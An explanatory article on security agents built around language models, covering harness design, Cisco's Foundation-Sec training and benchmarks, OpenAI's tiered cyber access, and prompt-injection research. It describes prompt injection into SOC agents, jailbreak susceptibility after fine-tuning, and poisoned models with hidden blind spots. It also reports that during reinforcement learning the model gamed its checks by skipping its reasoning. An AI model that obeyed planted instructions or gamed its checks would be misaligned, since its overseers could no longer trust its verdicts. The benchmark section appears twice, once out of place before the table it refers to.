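# Security agents built on specialised language models: how they are designed and what they should be allowed to do

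## What is a security agent with a specialised language model at its core?

A security agent is software that investigates threats to computer systems, and sometimes acts against them, by letting a language model choose which security tools to use and in what order. Human defenders already have these tools, such as log searches, vulnerability scanners and controls that disconnect a computer from the network. Some agents use a general model as its developer released it, while others use a specialised model, which has had further training on security text, tasks or behaviour. The main case is defending an organisation's own network, where monitoring software raises more alerts than people can comfortably examine.

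### From model to agent

A language model is a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text and code, and that answers text with more text. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 peer-reviewed papers on security agents, starts from the limits of a model by itself, which takes in a single prompt and returns a single response. Given a suspicious line from a log, the model can explain what the line probably means, but it cannot look up what happened on the same computer a minute earlier.

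Further training on security material changes what the model is likely to write, but it does not connect the model to any outside system. Developers hope the model will recognise an attack technique from a fragment of a command, or get the syntax of a log search right more often.

The connection comes from the harness, the ordinary software around the model. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) describes it as the layer through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools and keeps track of its work. Suppose an analyst asks whether someone has stolen an employee's password. The harness sends the model the question and a list of tools, with a description of each and the details each one needs. The model cannot run the tools itself, so it requests one through an exchange called a tool call. It writes a reply in a fixed format that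 names the tool and fills in the details, such as a search of the login records for this account over the last 24 hours. The harness picks out that request, runs the search and adds the result to the text that the model reads next.

The system becomes an agent when this exchange repeats. For example, the model reads the login records, finds a login from an unfamiliar country, then requests and reads the history of the device used. It continues until it writes a conclusion or the harness stops it, for instance after a set number of steps. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, describes agents as "typically just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop" (an LLM is a large language model).

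That guide reserves the word "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own steps. If programmers have fixed the steps in code and the model only does the work at each one, the guide calls the system a workflow. Many people use "agent" more loosely. Nie and colleagues found some papers that apply it to a single model with a tool, and others that apply it to a whole team of models with planners and critics. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes a borderline case, in which several models query log sources and interpret the results with some freedom over which action to take, but within a pipeline that the designers laid out beforehand. When a vendor offers an "agent", it is worth finding out whether the model or the code chooses the next step.

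A good deal of an agent's behaviour comes from outside the model. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* lists four layers (model, harness, tools and environment) and warns that a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool can leave even a well-trained model open to exploitation. Specialisation changes only the model, and a firm can do without it. According to Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, the cybersecurity company Trellix uses Claude, a general model, to triage and investigate security issues.

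### What a security operations centre does

A security operations centre, or SOC, is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. It does this by examining events. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide to handling attacks, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets. Login attempts and software updates are both events.

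No one can read every event. Security information and event management (SIEM) software collects the logs in one place and compares them with rules and a baseline of normal activity, as the Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) explains. It raises an alert when something matches a rule or departs from the baseline.

Most alerts turn out to be harmless. Often the rule has worked as intended, but the activity it caught is legitimate in that organisation. An alert's wording doesn't always show whether the activity is harmless. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded network activity through a SIEM and sampled 1,247 alerts. The largest group, 433 alerts, was for successful logins to a mail server, all of them benign. Another 187 were for web-server errors that anyone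 might cause by mistyping an address, but all of these came from an attacker probing the site.

Banstola, Irving and colleagues spent about fourteen months in the SOC of a large American university, where two of them worked shifts as analysts. Their paper, *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), describes how an analyst investigates a typical alert. The analyst first checks an outside address against services that track malicious ones. The SIEM then shows which internal address communicated with it at that time. A third system identifies the device using that internal address, and a fourth links the device to a person. Each lookup needs the result of the one before, and the four systems aren't connected, so analysts spend much of a shift copying values from one browser tab to the next. Deciding whether the alert is an intrusion or another false alarm takes a small fraction of the time.

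At the first stage of investigation, which SOCs call tier-1 triage, the analyst either closes the alert or escalates it to more experienced colleagues. Needless escalation wastes a colleague's attention. Closing an alert about a real attack is much more serious because it leaves the attacker free to continue, and, as Tsegai and colleagues point out, a closed alert may never get a second look.

If the verdict is that an attack is under way, the SOC takes response actions against the suspected attack, such as isolating a computer or disabling an account. Nelson and colleagues distinguish containment, which stops the incident from spreading, from eradication, which removes what the attacker left behind and closes the way in, for instance by deleting malware or fixing the flaw that let the attacker enter. Recovery follows, and involves restoring systems from clean backups, changing passwords,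 and checking that everything works before people rely on it again. The choice of action is not always obvious, even when the verdict is certain. Responders sometimes leave an attacker in place, inside a monitored area, to collect more evidence, but Nelson and colleagues warn that this delay can be dangerous because the attacker may gain further access.

Developers also build agents for security work outside the SOC. Nie and colleagues describe agents that search source code for vulnerabilities, and repair agents that locate a defect, write a patch and test that the program still works. Others analyse malware, usually without the source code, by combining the model's reasoning with tools that take programs apart. Agents can also carry out attacks. In a penetration test, a client authorises someone to break into its systems to find the weak points before attackers do, and an agent can do the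 reconnaissance, pick the tools and adapt when an attempt fails. All of these systems are called agents, but an error in a live attack is a very different problem from an error in a summary of alerts.

### One alert, three systems

Suppose an organisation receives an alert that an office computer has contacted an internet address listed as malicious. It could hand the alert to a playbook, a chatbot or an agent.

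A playbook is a fixed set of actions for a given type of event. It runs on software called SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response), often alongside the SIEM. In this case, the playbook might isolate the device and open a ticket if the address is on the list and the device is not a server. It does this within seconds and in the same way every time, and an engineer can read the rule beforehand and know what it will do. But suppose the address belongs to a hosting company that rented it to criminals long ago and now rents it to a supplier of office software. The playbook will still isolate the device unless somebody foresaw this case and wrote a condition for it.

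With a chatbot, the analyst pastes in the alert, and the model explains it, suggests that the address may have changed hands, and proposes a search to settle the question. The analyst then runs the search, reads the results, and may paste them in too. Most language-model products for SOCs work roughly like this, as "copilots" that suggest actions and leave the investigation to people, according to *AgentSOC* (2026). Analysts seem to use them for fairly modest purposes. Banstola and colleagues cite a study of 3,090 queries from 45 SOC analysts over ten months, in which the analysts mainly wanted help with interpreting technical data and polishing their writing, and kept the decisions for themselves. Even excellent advice from a chatbot can miss the point, because the model sees only what the analyst thought to paste. *The Evolution of Agentic AI in Cybersecurity* (2025) argues for moving beyond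 chatbots for this reason, because SOC evidence is held in tools and a model without access to them works from static text.

An agent runs the searches itself. It looks up the address and finds that two reputation services disagree about it. It searches the logs for the device and sees that the traffic began a minute after a routine software update. It checks whether other computers with the same update contacted the same address, finds thirty that did, and recommends closing the alert, with the evidence attached. No one scripted these steps in advance. If the logs had shown a new administrator account created in that same minute, the agent would have run a different search next and probably made a different recommendation.

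The Companion, the agent the researchers built for the university SOC, follows the chain of lookups and drafts a report, but leaves the decision to the analyst. An agent with response tools could also isolate the computer.

Direct comparisons on identical alerts are rare. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) includes a small one, in which static rules and a general language model, Mistral, each sorted six synthetic alerts into "escalate" and "close". Neither raised a false alarm. The model caught every alert that deserved escalation, while the rules caught 75%, which with only six alerts must mean three out of four. The survey concludes that language-model triage can reduce missed detections. That may well be true, but a difference of one alert is barely evidence for it.

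The agent's flexibility also has drawbacks. Anthropic lists higher costs and compounding errors among them, and recommends workflows where predictability matters. If the model misreads the results of the first search, it will choose the second one badly, and a tidy final report may hide where the error occurred.

### What is new

Security software has long acted without human approval. Firewalls, for example, block traffic by rule thousands of times a day. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider automatic containment for some incidents, such as quarantining malware or moving a compromised computer to an isolated network. They would also consider letting an internet provider act automatically on an organisation's behalf during a large flood of hostile traffic. Wrong automatic actions are also an old problem. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly configured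 SOAR platform may classify ordinary behaviour as an attack and disrupt services by responding to it.

Generative AI has changed how the system arrives at the action. Sasha Slankamenac, an AI architect at the firm Dariel, told IT-Online that it adds the ability to read context, pull together evidence from different sources and "choose between possible actions".

This matters to anyone accountable for the system. A person who approves a playbook rule has in effect approved every action that follows from it, including the bad ones. An agent's owner has no such rule to review. The owner can decide beforehand which actions the agent can take and which need a person's agreement, but cannot list the circumstances in which the agent will choose each one.

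### Authority and autonomy

The decisions about an agent's authority and its autonomy level are easy to confuse. Authority is what the agent may do, to which targets, on whose behalf and for how long. The autonomy level is how independently it may use that authority, from offering advice to acting first and having its actions reviewed afterwards.

An agent can have the authority to act but very little autonomy in doing so. For example, when a fraudulent email reaches forty mailboxes, an organisation may authorise the agent to delete that message from staff mailboxes, on behalf of the SOC, until the incident closes. It may also put an approval gate on the delete tool, so that a named analyst must approve each deletion first. Removing the gate would increase the agent's autonomy without changing its authority. If the organisation kept the gate but barred the agent from the directors' mailboxes,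 the agent would have less authority and would still need approval for every deletion elsewhere.

The university's Companion has the opposite combination. Once an analyst opens an investigation, the agent chooses and runs its own searches, then drafts a report. But all its tools are read-only, so it has no authority to change anything in the SOC's systems.

Official guidance also separates an agent's privileges from its autonomy. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists execution privileges as one of an agent's attributes and separately describes agents as systems meant to operate without continuous human intervention. A vendor's promise of "a human in the loop" therefore concerns autonomy, and a buyer cannot infer from it how much the agent could do if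 the human approved its actions without reading them.

### Two kinds of containment

"Containment" also needs care because it has two meanings. In incident response, it means stopping the attacker from spreading. Writers on AI also use it for limits on the damage that an AI system's own mistakes can do. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* advises buyers to ask about containment mechanisms that "reduce the blast radius of errors". In security, blast radius means reach, the number of systems or people that one action can affect. "Error containment" is a clearer name for the second meaning.

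A read-only agent needs almost no added safeguards to contain its errors well. According to Banstola and colleagues, when the Companion goes wrong, the result is a wasted investigation. An agent that can isolate computers is harder to limit, because containing an attack may conflict with containing the agent's own mistakes. Isolating fifty computers in ten seconds might stop ransomware from spreading further, but if the verdict was wrong, fifty people can't work until somebody notices. A cap of five computers an hour would reduce that mistake to a tenth of its size, but it would also leave forty-five machines open to the ransomware.

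There is a real risk that models memorise these benchmarks. Weerawardhena and colleagues searched Primus-Reasoning, another team's training set for security models, and found 75% to 92% of CTIBench's root-cause questions in it, depending on the search method.

Cisco's claim that the small model also performs "on par" with Llama-3.3-70B on security benchmarks is generous. Across all ten security tests in the report, it was ahead on three, level on one and behind on six. Two of the three wins were on root-cause mapping, one with older records and one with recent ones. On SecBench, a test of broad security knowledge, it scored 72.5 against 84.2, and even the general Llama model of its own size scored 74.9. The apparent win over GPT-OSS-120B at technique extraction is also somewhat suspect. A smaller model from the same OpenAI family scored 47.8 on the same 60 descriptions, so GPT-OSS-120B's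 28.2 probably reflects the test more than the larger model's ability.

The last row, multi-step reasoning, may be the most important for an agent, because an investigation is a chain of inferences. It is also where the small model falls furthest behind the larger ones in the table. Reinforcement learning raised root-cause mapping by 5.8 points and technique extraction by 9.7, but multi-step reasoning fell from 44.0 to 41.1.

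The losses outside security are mostly modest. After continued pretraining, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 61.7 to 59.3. The loss was larger for the chat version. Weerawardhena and colleagues report that it scored 60.2 on MMLU, against 67.9 for Meta's chat model of the same size, and 67.7 on BigBenchHard, a reasoning test, against 72.5. The 2026 report used a different test set-up and found a gap of only 3.8 points on MMLU between the same two models, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

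The reasoning version recovered much of this. It came within 1.5 points of Meta's chat model on MMLU and beat it on BigBenchHard, but it was 4.6 points worse at competition mathematics. It scored 83.7 against 86.2 on a test of following precise instructions. That difference is close to the margin of error, but even a small loss could be a nuisance in an agent, which has to write every tool call in a fixed format.

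Answer format can greatly affect a model's test score. DeepHat, a model built for offensive security, scored 80.8 for severity prediction in Cisco's 2025 report but 4.5 in the 2026 report. The later test required the answer on the last line of the response, and DeepHat often put it elsewhere.

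## What does specialising the model for security change?

Specialising a model for security can change what it knows about security or which security requests it refuses. Either can change without the other. For example, a model could learn thousands of attack techniques and still decline to explain them. Cisco, the network equipment company, built Foundation-Sec-8B mainly to add knowledge, while OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, built GPT‑5.5‑Cyber mainly to reduce refusals.

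### How Cisco trained Foundation-Sec-8B

Cisco built Foundation-Sec-8B from Llama 3.1-8B, a small general model from Meta with eight billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Meta had pretrained the model to predict the next fragment of text across a very large general collection. Cisco then continued the same process on security text alone, a step known as continued pretraining.

Much of the work went into finding text to train on. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*, Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025) describe a web crawler that collected more than 4 tebibytes of raw data. They kept just under 25 gibibytes, or about 0.6%. They first looked for pages containing any of about 800 security terms, but this let in too much irrelevant material, so they trained a small classifier on 26,000 documents labelled by another language model. They chose not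 to filter an existing web collection such as FineWeb because its test for good English would have removed descriptions of software vulnerabilities, which are full of code and abbreviations.

The result was 5.1 billion tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. Cisco's report of January 2026 gives 8 billion for the same model. The smaller figure is probably more reliable because the team explained how they arrived at it.

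A model at this stage continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, turned it into a chat model in two steps. They first used supervised fine-tuning, which trained it on requests paired with good answers. They then used preference optimisation, which compared pairs of answers to the same request and made the better one more likely. They avoided teaching new security facts in these steps because earlier research suggested that doing so makes a model more likely to invent things. The chat model's security knowledge therefore comes mainly from pretraining by both Meta and Cisco.

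In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) returned to the pretrained model to build the reasoning version. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate about two million examples with written reasoning before each answer, then fine-tuned the model on them. Just over a quarter of the examples concerned security, and about a third were mathematics and code. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the model wrote five answers to each question, a program marked each one right or wrong, and training made the correct answers more likely. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

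During reinforcement learning, the program at first checked only the final answer, so the model learned to skip the reasoning. Sometimes it wrote only "No" where the reasoning belonged, then gave a correct answer. Cisco added a penalty for missing, very short or repetitive reasoning. This matters to a SOC because Yang and colleagues present the written reasoning as something an analyst can audit. The penalty makes sure there is some reasoning to read, but it does not check that the reasoning produced the answer.

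### What the model gained and lost

Cisco's main evidence comes from CTIBench, a set of tests on cyber threat intelligence, which is knowledge about attackers and their methods. The 2026 report uses four of its tasks:

- For multiple choice, the model answers 2,500 questions about security frameworks, standards and regulations, with four options each.
- For root-cause mapping, it reads the public record of a particular vulnerability and names the general type of weakness behind it, from a standard catalogue. A record about a program that writes past the end of its memory, for example, belongs under "out-of-bounds write".
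- For severity prediction, it rates how serious a vulnerability is, on the industry's usual scoring system.
- For technique extraction, it reads a description of an attack and lists the techniques in it. There are only 60 descriptions.

Yang and colleagues compared their reasoning model with two larger general models: Llama-3.3-70B, about nine times its size, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, about fifteen times its size. They also tested GPT-5, which OpenAI sells as a service. Cisco made the tests in the last two rows of the table.

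| Test | Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 69.1 | 69.2 | 71.4 | 81.9 |
| Root-cause mapping | 75.3 | 68.4 | 71.2 | 72.8 |
| Severity prediction | 85.6 | 84.1 | 88.3 | 90.3 |
| Technique extraction | 49.1 | 51.9 | 28.2 | 57.8 |
| Root-cause mapping, recent records | 70.4 | 60.7 | 66.1 | 70.1 |
| Multi-step security reasoning | 41.1 | 50.7 | 49.6 | 64.3 |

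On the root-cause task, a model small enough to run on a single graphics card beat every other model in the comparison, including GPT-5. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain this, because the model also matched GPT-5 on the test of recent records, which uses vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025 that Cisco picked as unseen data. Memorisation is still a risk with these benchmarks. When Weerawardhena and colleagues checked Primus-Reasoning, another team's training set for security models, they found between 75% and 92% of CTIBench's root-cause questions in it, depending on how they searched.

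Cisco also says that the small model performs "on par" with Llama-3.3-70B on security benchmarks. That is a generous reading of the report's ten security tests, in which the small model was ahead on three, level on one and behind on six. Two of the three wins were on the same task, root-cause mapping, tested once with older records and once with recent ones. On SecBench, a test of broad security knowledge, the small model scored 72.5, below both Llama-3.3-70B (84.2) and the general Llama model of its own size (74.9). Its apparent win over GPT-OSS-120B at technique extraction is also somewhat doubtful. A smaller model from the same OpenAI family scored 47.8 on those 60 descriptions, so GPT-OSS-120B's 28.2 probably has more to do with the test than with the model's knowledge.

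The last row, multi-step reasoning, may be the most important for an agent because an investigation is a chain of inferences. It is also where the small model falls furthest behind the larger ones in the table. Reinforcement learning raised root-cause mapping by 5.8 points and technique extraction by 9.7, but multi-step reasoning fell from 44.0 to 41.1.

The losses outside security are mostly modest. After continued pretraining, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 61.7 to 59.3. Weerawardhena and colleagues found a larger gap for the chat version, which scored 60.2 on MMLU, against 67.9 for Meta's own chat model of the same size, and 67.7 against 72.5 on BigBenchHard, a reasoning test. The 2026 report used a different test set-up and found a gap of only 3.8 points on MMLU between the same two models, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

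The reasoning version recovered much of this. It came within 1.5 points of Meta's chat model on MMLU and beat it on BigBenchHard, but it was 4.6 points worse at competition mathematics. It scored 83.7 on a test of following precise instructions, compared with 86.2 for Meta's model. That difference is close to the margin of error, but even a small loss in this skill could be a nuisance in an agent, which has to write every tool call in a fixed format.

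Answer format can greatly affect a model's score. DeepHat, a model for offensive security, scored 80.8 for severity prediction in Cisco's 2025 report but 4.5 in the 2026 report. The later test required the answer on the last line of the response, and DeepHat often failed to put it there.

None of these scores measures how well a model would act in a SOC. In a multiple-choice test, the model picks one answer from a list, whereas an agent investigating a strange connection has to decide which log to search, notice that a record is missing, and judge when it has enough evidence to stop. These tests also penalise all wrong answers equally, although some wrong verdicts on alerts do more harm than others. None of the twenty benchmarks in the 2026 report gives the model a security tool. Weerawardhena and colleagues also found that common security benchmarks cover application security extensively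 but include relatively little on security operations, which is the work of a SOC. Benchmarks that replay whole investigations are closer to that work.

### Changing what the model refuses

Legitimate security work often resembles criminal activity. To check whether a patch works, a defender may need the same program an attacker would use to exploit the flaw. General models from commercial developers therefore refuse some legitimate requests, and Kassianik and colleagues name these restrictions as one of the barriers that keep security teams from using the best models.

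OpenAI responded by letting verified defenders request more access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of access in place in May of that year.

Ordinary users had GPT‑5.5 with its standard safeguards. A classifier, which is separate software that screens conversations, may flag a request, and the model itself may decline it and offer something safer.

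People and organisations that passed OpenAI's vetting could use GPT‑5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber. The classifiers blocked less for these users, so the model could help them find vulnerabilities, analyse malware, reverse-engineer programs, write detection rules and check patches. The safeguards still blocked credential theft, malware deployment, techniques for hiding or staying in a system, and attacks on other people's systems.

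GPT‑5.5‑Cyber was the most permissive. OpenAI offered it as a limited preview, with stronger verification and monitoring, to defenders responsible for critical infrastructure, for work such as authorised penetration tests. From June 2026, individuals who used the most capable and permissive models had to turn on extra account protection, while organisations could instead attest that their sign-in system resists phishing. Without these safeguards, a thief with a verified defender's password would get the defender's permissions.

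OpenAI illustrates the levels with a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. When prompted for a working demonstration of the exploit, standard GPT‑5.5 refuses, or offers a version scanner and log searches instead, while GPT‑5.5 with Trusted Access writes the exploit and documents it. When prompted to test the exploit on a live website, GPT‑5.5 with Trusted Access declines and suggests a check that involves no exploit, while GPT‑5.5‑Cyber builds the attack and shows that it works on a local test server. Because the model cannot tell from the prompt whether the user owns the website, assurance at this level has to come from vetting the account and monitoring its use.

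OpenAI still recommended GPT‑5.5 with Trusted Access as the starting point for most defenders. It said that the Cyber preview was "primarily trained to be more permissive" and that it did not expect the preview to do better on every security evaluation. A team that switched to the preview for better log analysis would probably have been disappointed. The preview is useful when GPT‑5.5 with Trusted Access still refuses authorised work, which mostly happens when a team attacks a system to test it.

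Refusals work differently in Cisco's models because anyone can download and run them. Yang and colleagues tested the reasoning model on 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test of refusal. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation), the model refused or safely handled 54.25% of the requests. A suitable system prompt raised this to 93%, and adding a separate filter raised it to 98.25%. Whoever runs the model can change or remove both the prompt and the filter, which together added 44 percentage points. This gives both SOCs and attackers more freedom than OpenAI's programme does.

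Neither approach does much to prevent an agent's mistaken response actions. Refusal training and classifiers target requests that would help an attacker, and "isolate this computer" is not one of them. A cautious model may well disconnect fifty uncompromised machines if it wrongly concludes that they are compromised and has a tool to disconnect them. A harness that offers only log searches prevents this, even with the most permissive model.

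### Can security training make prompt injection easier?

An agent in a SOC constantly reads text that attackers have written, such as emails, file names and web requests. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker plants an instruction in that text, for instance to treat the sender as trusted, in the hope that the agent will obey it. In a related attack, the jailbreak, the user writes a prompt designed to make the model break its safety rules.

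Further training can damage a model's defences. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that this may happen even when the person doing the training doesn't intend it. In Cisco's *Fine Tuning LLMs Breaks Their Safety and Security Alignment*, fine-tuned models were more than three times as susceptible to jailbreaks as the originals, and the company warns that entirely harmless training data can cause the problem.

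*CyberLLMInstruct* (2025) tested this with security data. The researchers assembled 54,928 pairs of instructions and answers, fine-tuned seven models on them, and attacked the models before and after. Llama 3.1 8B's score against prompt injection fell from 0.95 to 0.15, on a scale where 1 is safest.

That is a very large drop, but the dataset differs greatly from ordinary security text. More than a third of it concerns malware, and another quarter covers phishing and other ways of deceiving people. The answers describe attacks step by step, though without working code. The study also used mostly single-step tests and did not separate the effect of the malicious content from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

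The same team repeated the experiment with a different testing tool in *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data* (ElZemity, Arief and Li, 2025), fine-tuning four models on the same data. The models failed between 7.8% and 9.5% of the prompt-injection tests before fine-tuning, and between 63.2% and 72.0% afterwards. The paper calls this independent validation, but it is a weaker check than a replication by other researchers, because the team and the dataset were the same.

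The more useful part of the follow-up is its attempted remedy. The team used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to rewrite every training pair, keeping the technical content but adding warnings about misuse, a statement of the legal limits and an explanation of how defenders use the information. They chose DeepSeek-R1 partly because it has fewer safeguards, as many commercial models had refused to process the material. They then fine-tuned the four original models on the rewritten pairs. Mistral 7B, which had gone from 9.1% to 68.7% on the original data, came out at 6.3%, and the other three also ended up slightly safer than before any fine-tuning.

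Fine-tuning on security material does not have to weaken a model, and how the examples present the material seems to matter a great deal. But the 6.3% figure is weak evidence about agents, because the prompt-injection category mixed jailbreaks and disguised text with instructions hidden in documents. A model trained on thousands of warnings about misuse may improve its overall score by getting better at declining harmful requests, yet still obey a hidden instruction to close an alert.

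Developers can also train for resistance directly. *EAGER* (2025) does this for a model that answers cybersecurity questions. Each training example contains an input *x* with an injected instruction, a safe answer *y<sub>s</sub>* that ignores the instruction, and an unsafe answer *y<sub>u</sub>* that follows it. Training then reduces the quantity

$$L = \log p(y_u \mid x) - \log p(y_s \mid x)$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to an answer. The quantity falls when the safe answer becomes more likely or the unsafe one less likely.

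*Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) took the more drastic step of training models only to summarise, starting from models that had never learned to follow instructions in general. Injections succeeded much less often than against ordinary instruction-following models, but some still worked. The method might suit a component that only summarises suspicious emails, but it seems less suited to the model at the centre of an agent, which has to follow an analyst's instructions and choose among tools.

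Weerawardhena and colleagues say they did not explicitly train Foundation-Sec's chat model to resist jailbreaks or prompt injection, and they recommend additional safeguards. The collapse reported in *CyberLLMInstruct* may not carry over to Foundation-Sec, because Cisco used a very different mix of data. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that studies in this area differ so much in their assumptions and measures that their results are hard to compare. A SOC that fine-tunes a model would do better to attack its own version before and after training, by planting instructions in the kinds of logs and emails the agent will read.

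A specialised model from somebody else could also contain a deliberate blind spot. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) examines how an attacker could fine-tune a model to have one while still performing well in general. Good benchmark scores would then help the attacker, because they would make a SOC more likely to install the model.

### A small specialised model or a large general one?

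Security logs contain usernames, internal addresses and sometimes passwords, and some organisations cannot send them to an outside company. These organisations can run a downloadable model on their own computers, whether it is a small one or a large one such as Llama-3.3-70B or GPT-OSS-120B. Specialisation may let them use a small model, which needs less hardware. At two bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 gigabytes of memory, and a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 140.

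A small model also does less computation for each token, so it should be cheaper and faster on the same hardware, which matters when there are thousands of alerts a day. A reasoning model loses some of this advantage because it writes out its reasoning before every answer. It could lose the rest if it needs more searches to reach a verdict, or if analysts have to redo its work.

The first argument for using a large general model is its test scores. GPT-5 beat Foundation-Sec's reasoning model on eight of Cisco's ten security tests, although Cisco had given it no special security training. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so a small model has to improve a good deal just to keep the gap from growing.

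Knowledge stored in the model may also matter less once the model has tools. Kassianik and colleagues list scores for SecGemini, a security version of Google's Gemini Flash that can consult live threat intelligence. It scored 86.1% on root-cause mapping, compared with 72.0% for their own pretrained model. The comparison mixes a better model, security tuning and live information, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Still, an agent that can look up vulnerabilities depends less on what its model learned in training, and it can find those made public after training ended.

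Even Cisco doesn't rely only on its own small models. In OpenAI's announcement of GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, Cisco's chief security officer, Anthony Grieco, praises GPT‑5.5 but adds that the "true value of this technology isn't found in the model alone" and points to the framework around it. A partner's quote like this is marketing, but it is consistent with Trellix's choice of a general model for triage.

On present evidence, general models look better suited to directing an investigation, because they are far ahead at multi-step reasoning. Foundation-Sec makes more sense for narrow, repetitive work, such as labelling thousands of vulnerability records by type. An organisation that must keep its logs in-house should compare Foundation-Sec with the larger downloadable models as well as with the hosted services it can't use. A fair comparison would run each model in the same harness, with the same tools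 and alerts, and measure missed attacks, needless escalations and the cost of each completed investigation.

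## How is the agent built around the model?

Most of a security agent is its harness, the software around the model. The harness prepares the alert before the model reads it, runs the searches the model requests, and uses the model's conclusion to open a case or take an action. An invented example shows what each of these parts does and how it can go wrong.

At 02:14 on a Tuesday, someone logs in remotely to laptop LT-0417, which belongs to Dana, a payroll clerk. The login uses Dana's account and comes from another computer inside the company. A detection rule for remote logins at night raises an alert.

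### Preparing the alert

The harness first looks up the facts any analyst would check. The inventory lists Dana as the laptop's owner, the source address belongs to a desktop computer in the warehouse, and neither Dana nor the laptop has caused another alert in the past three days. These lookups take no judgement, so code can run the same ones every time. But a mistake here is hard to notice later. If the inventory is out of date and the laptop now belongs to someone in IT support, the model will analyse the alert as if the laptop were still Dana's.

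Some SOCs also have a fixed rule that closes alerts at this stage, for instance if the login came from one of the company's own computers. That rule would have closed the alert about Dana's laptop, because the warehouse computer belongs to the company.

Next, the harness adds reference material, often through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software cuts documents into short passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question in the same way, then fetches the passages whose numbers are closest. *CyberGuardian* (Paduraru, Patilea and Stefanescu, 2024) describes an assistant for SOC analysts that searches two collections this way. It searches the organisation's own documents first, and a general security library only if nothing there scores above 0.85 for similarity.

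The closest passage may still be irrelevant. A page about remote logins to servers could easily outrank the one about laptops. *CyberGuardian 2* (Paduraru, Patilea and Stefanescu, 2025) therefore describes a successor system, built on a newer model, that has the model check whether the retrieved text is relevant. The model later checks whether the documents support the final answer and whether that answer addresses the question. These checks probably catch some errors, but a model that misread a passage once may misread it again when checking.

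When the right document is known in advance, the harness can fetch it directly. Elastic, which sells SIEM software and has published several accounts of its own SOC, attaches an investigation guide to each detection rule and looks it up by the rule's identifier. In Dana's case, the guide might include a note that support staff sometimes repair laptops at night, with instructions to look for a support ticket, then check where the login came from and what ran afterwards. The guide makes investigations more consistent, but if it is outdated, they will all repeat its errors.

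### Choosing and running a search

The model now has the alert, the background facts, the guide and a list of tools. Both versions of CyberGuardian use ReAct, an agent loop in which the model reasons between tool calls. The model may pick the wrong tool, especially from a long list. Paduraru and colleagues found that matching keywords in the request to tags on the tools helped their model more than tool descriptions alone did.

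Each tool has a typed interface, which specifies the details a call must contain and the form they must take. The login search might need an account name, a start time and an end time, while the isolation tool needs a device identifier and a reason. If the model writes "last night" as the start time, the harness rejects the call and returns an error, and the model tries again. Some software prevents this mistake by letting the model choose only tokens that keep the call in the right format.

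Sharma and Mehta (2025), in *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, argue that accuracy with tools depends more on correct details and a strict format than on the model's size. They measure the format with an executable-call rate:

$$\text{executable-call rate} = \frac{\text{calls whose details fit the tool's format}}{\text{all calls}}$$

Whether a tool call's details are correct is measured separately from whether its format is valid, and correct details matter a great deal for response actions. Suppose the model swaps two digits and issues a call to isolate LT-0471. If a laptop with that number exists, the call still fits the format, and the wrong person loses their connection. The harness could catch this by checking that the device appears in the current case, but only if an engineer has written that check.

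Once a call passes, the harness runs it with its own access to the log system and returns the result. Searches can fail in mundane ways. Elastic found that its agents compared names with the wrong capitalisation, searched for fields that didn't exist in the log, and repeated searches whose results they already had. The model can at least see from an error message that something went wrong. An empty result is more dangerous because it looks the same whether nothing happened or the model searched in the wrong place.

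### The laptop investigation

For Dana's laptop, the model makes five searches, each chosen after reading the result of the previous one.

| Search | Result | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Support tickets for LT-0417, past week | None | No recorded repair explains the login, although support staff sometimes forget to open a ticket |
| Logins to Dana's account, past 24 hours | Eleven failed attempts from the warehouse computer between 02:09 and 02:13, then the successful one | Someone was probably guessing the password |
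| Logins to the warehouse computer, same night | A contractor's account connected from outside the company at 01:50 | An intruder may have come in through the contractor's account |
| Programs started on LT-0417 since 02:14 | At 02:16, a program that copies passwords from the laptop's memory | Neither Dana nor a support engineer has an obvious reason to run this |
| Network connections from LT-0417 since 02:16 | An open connection to the payroll file server | The intruder may still be active, and may be copying payroll files |

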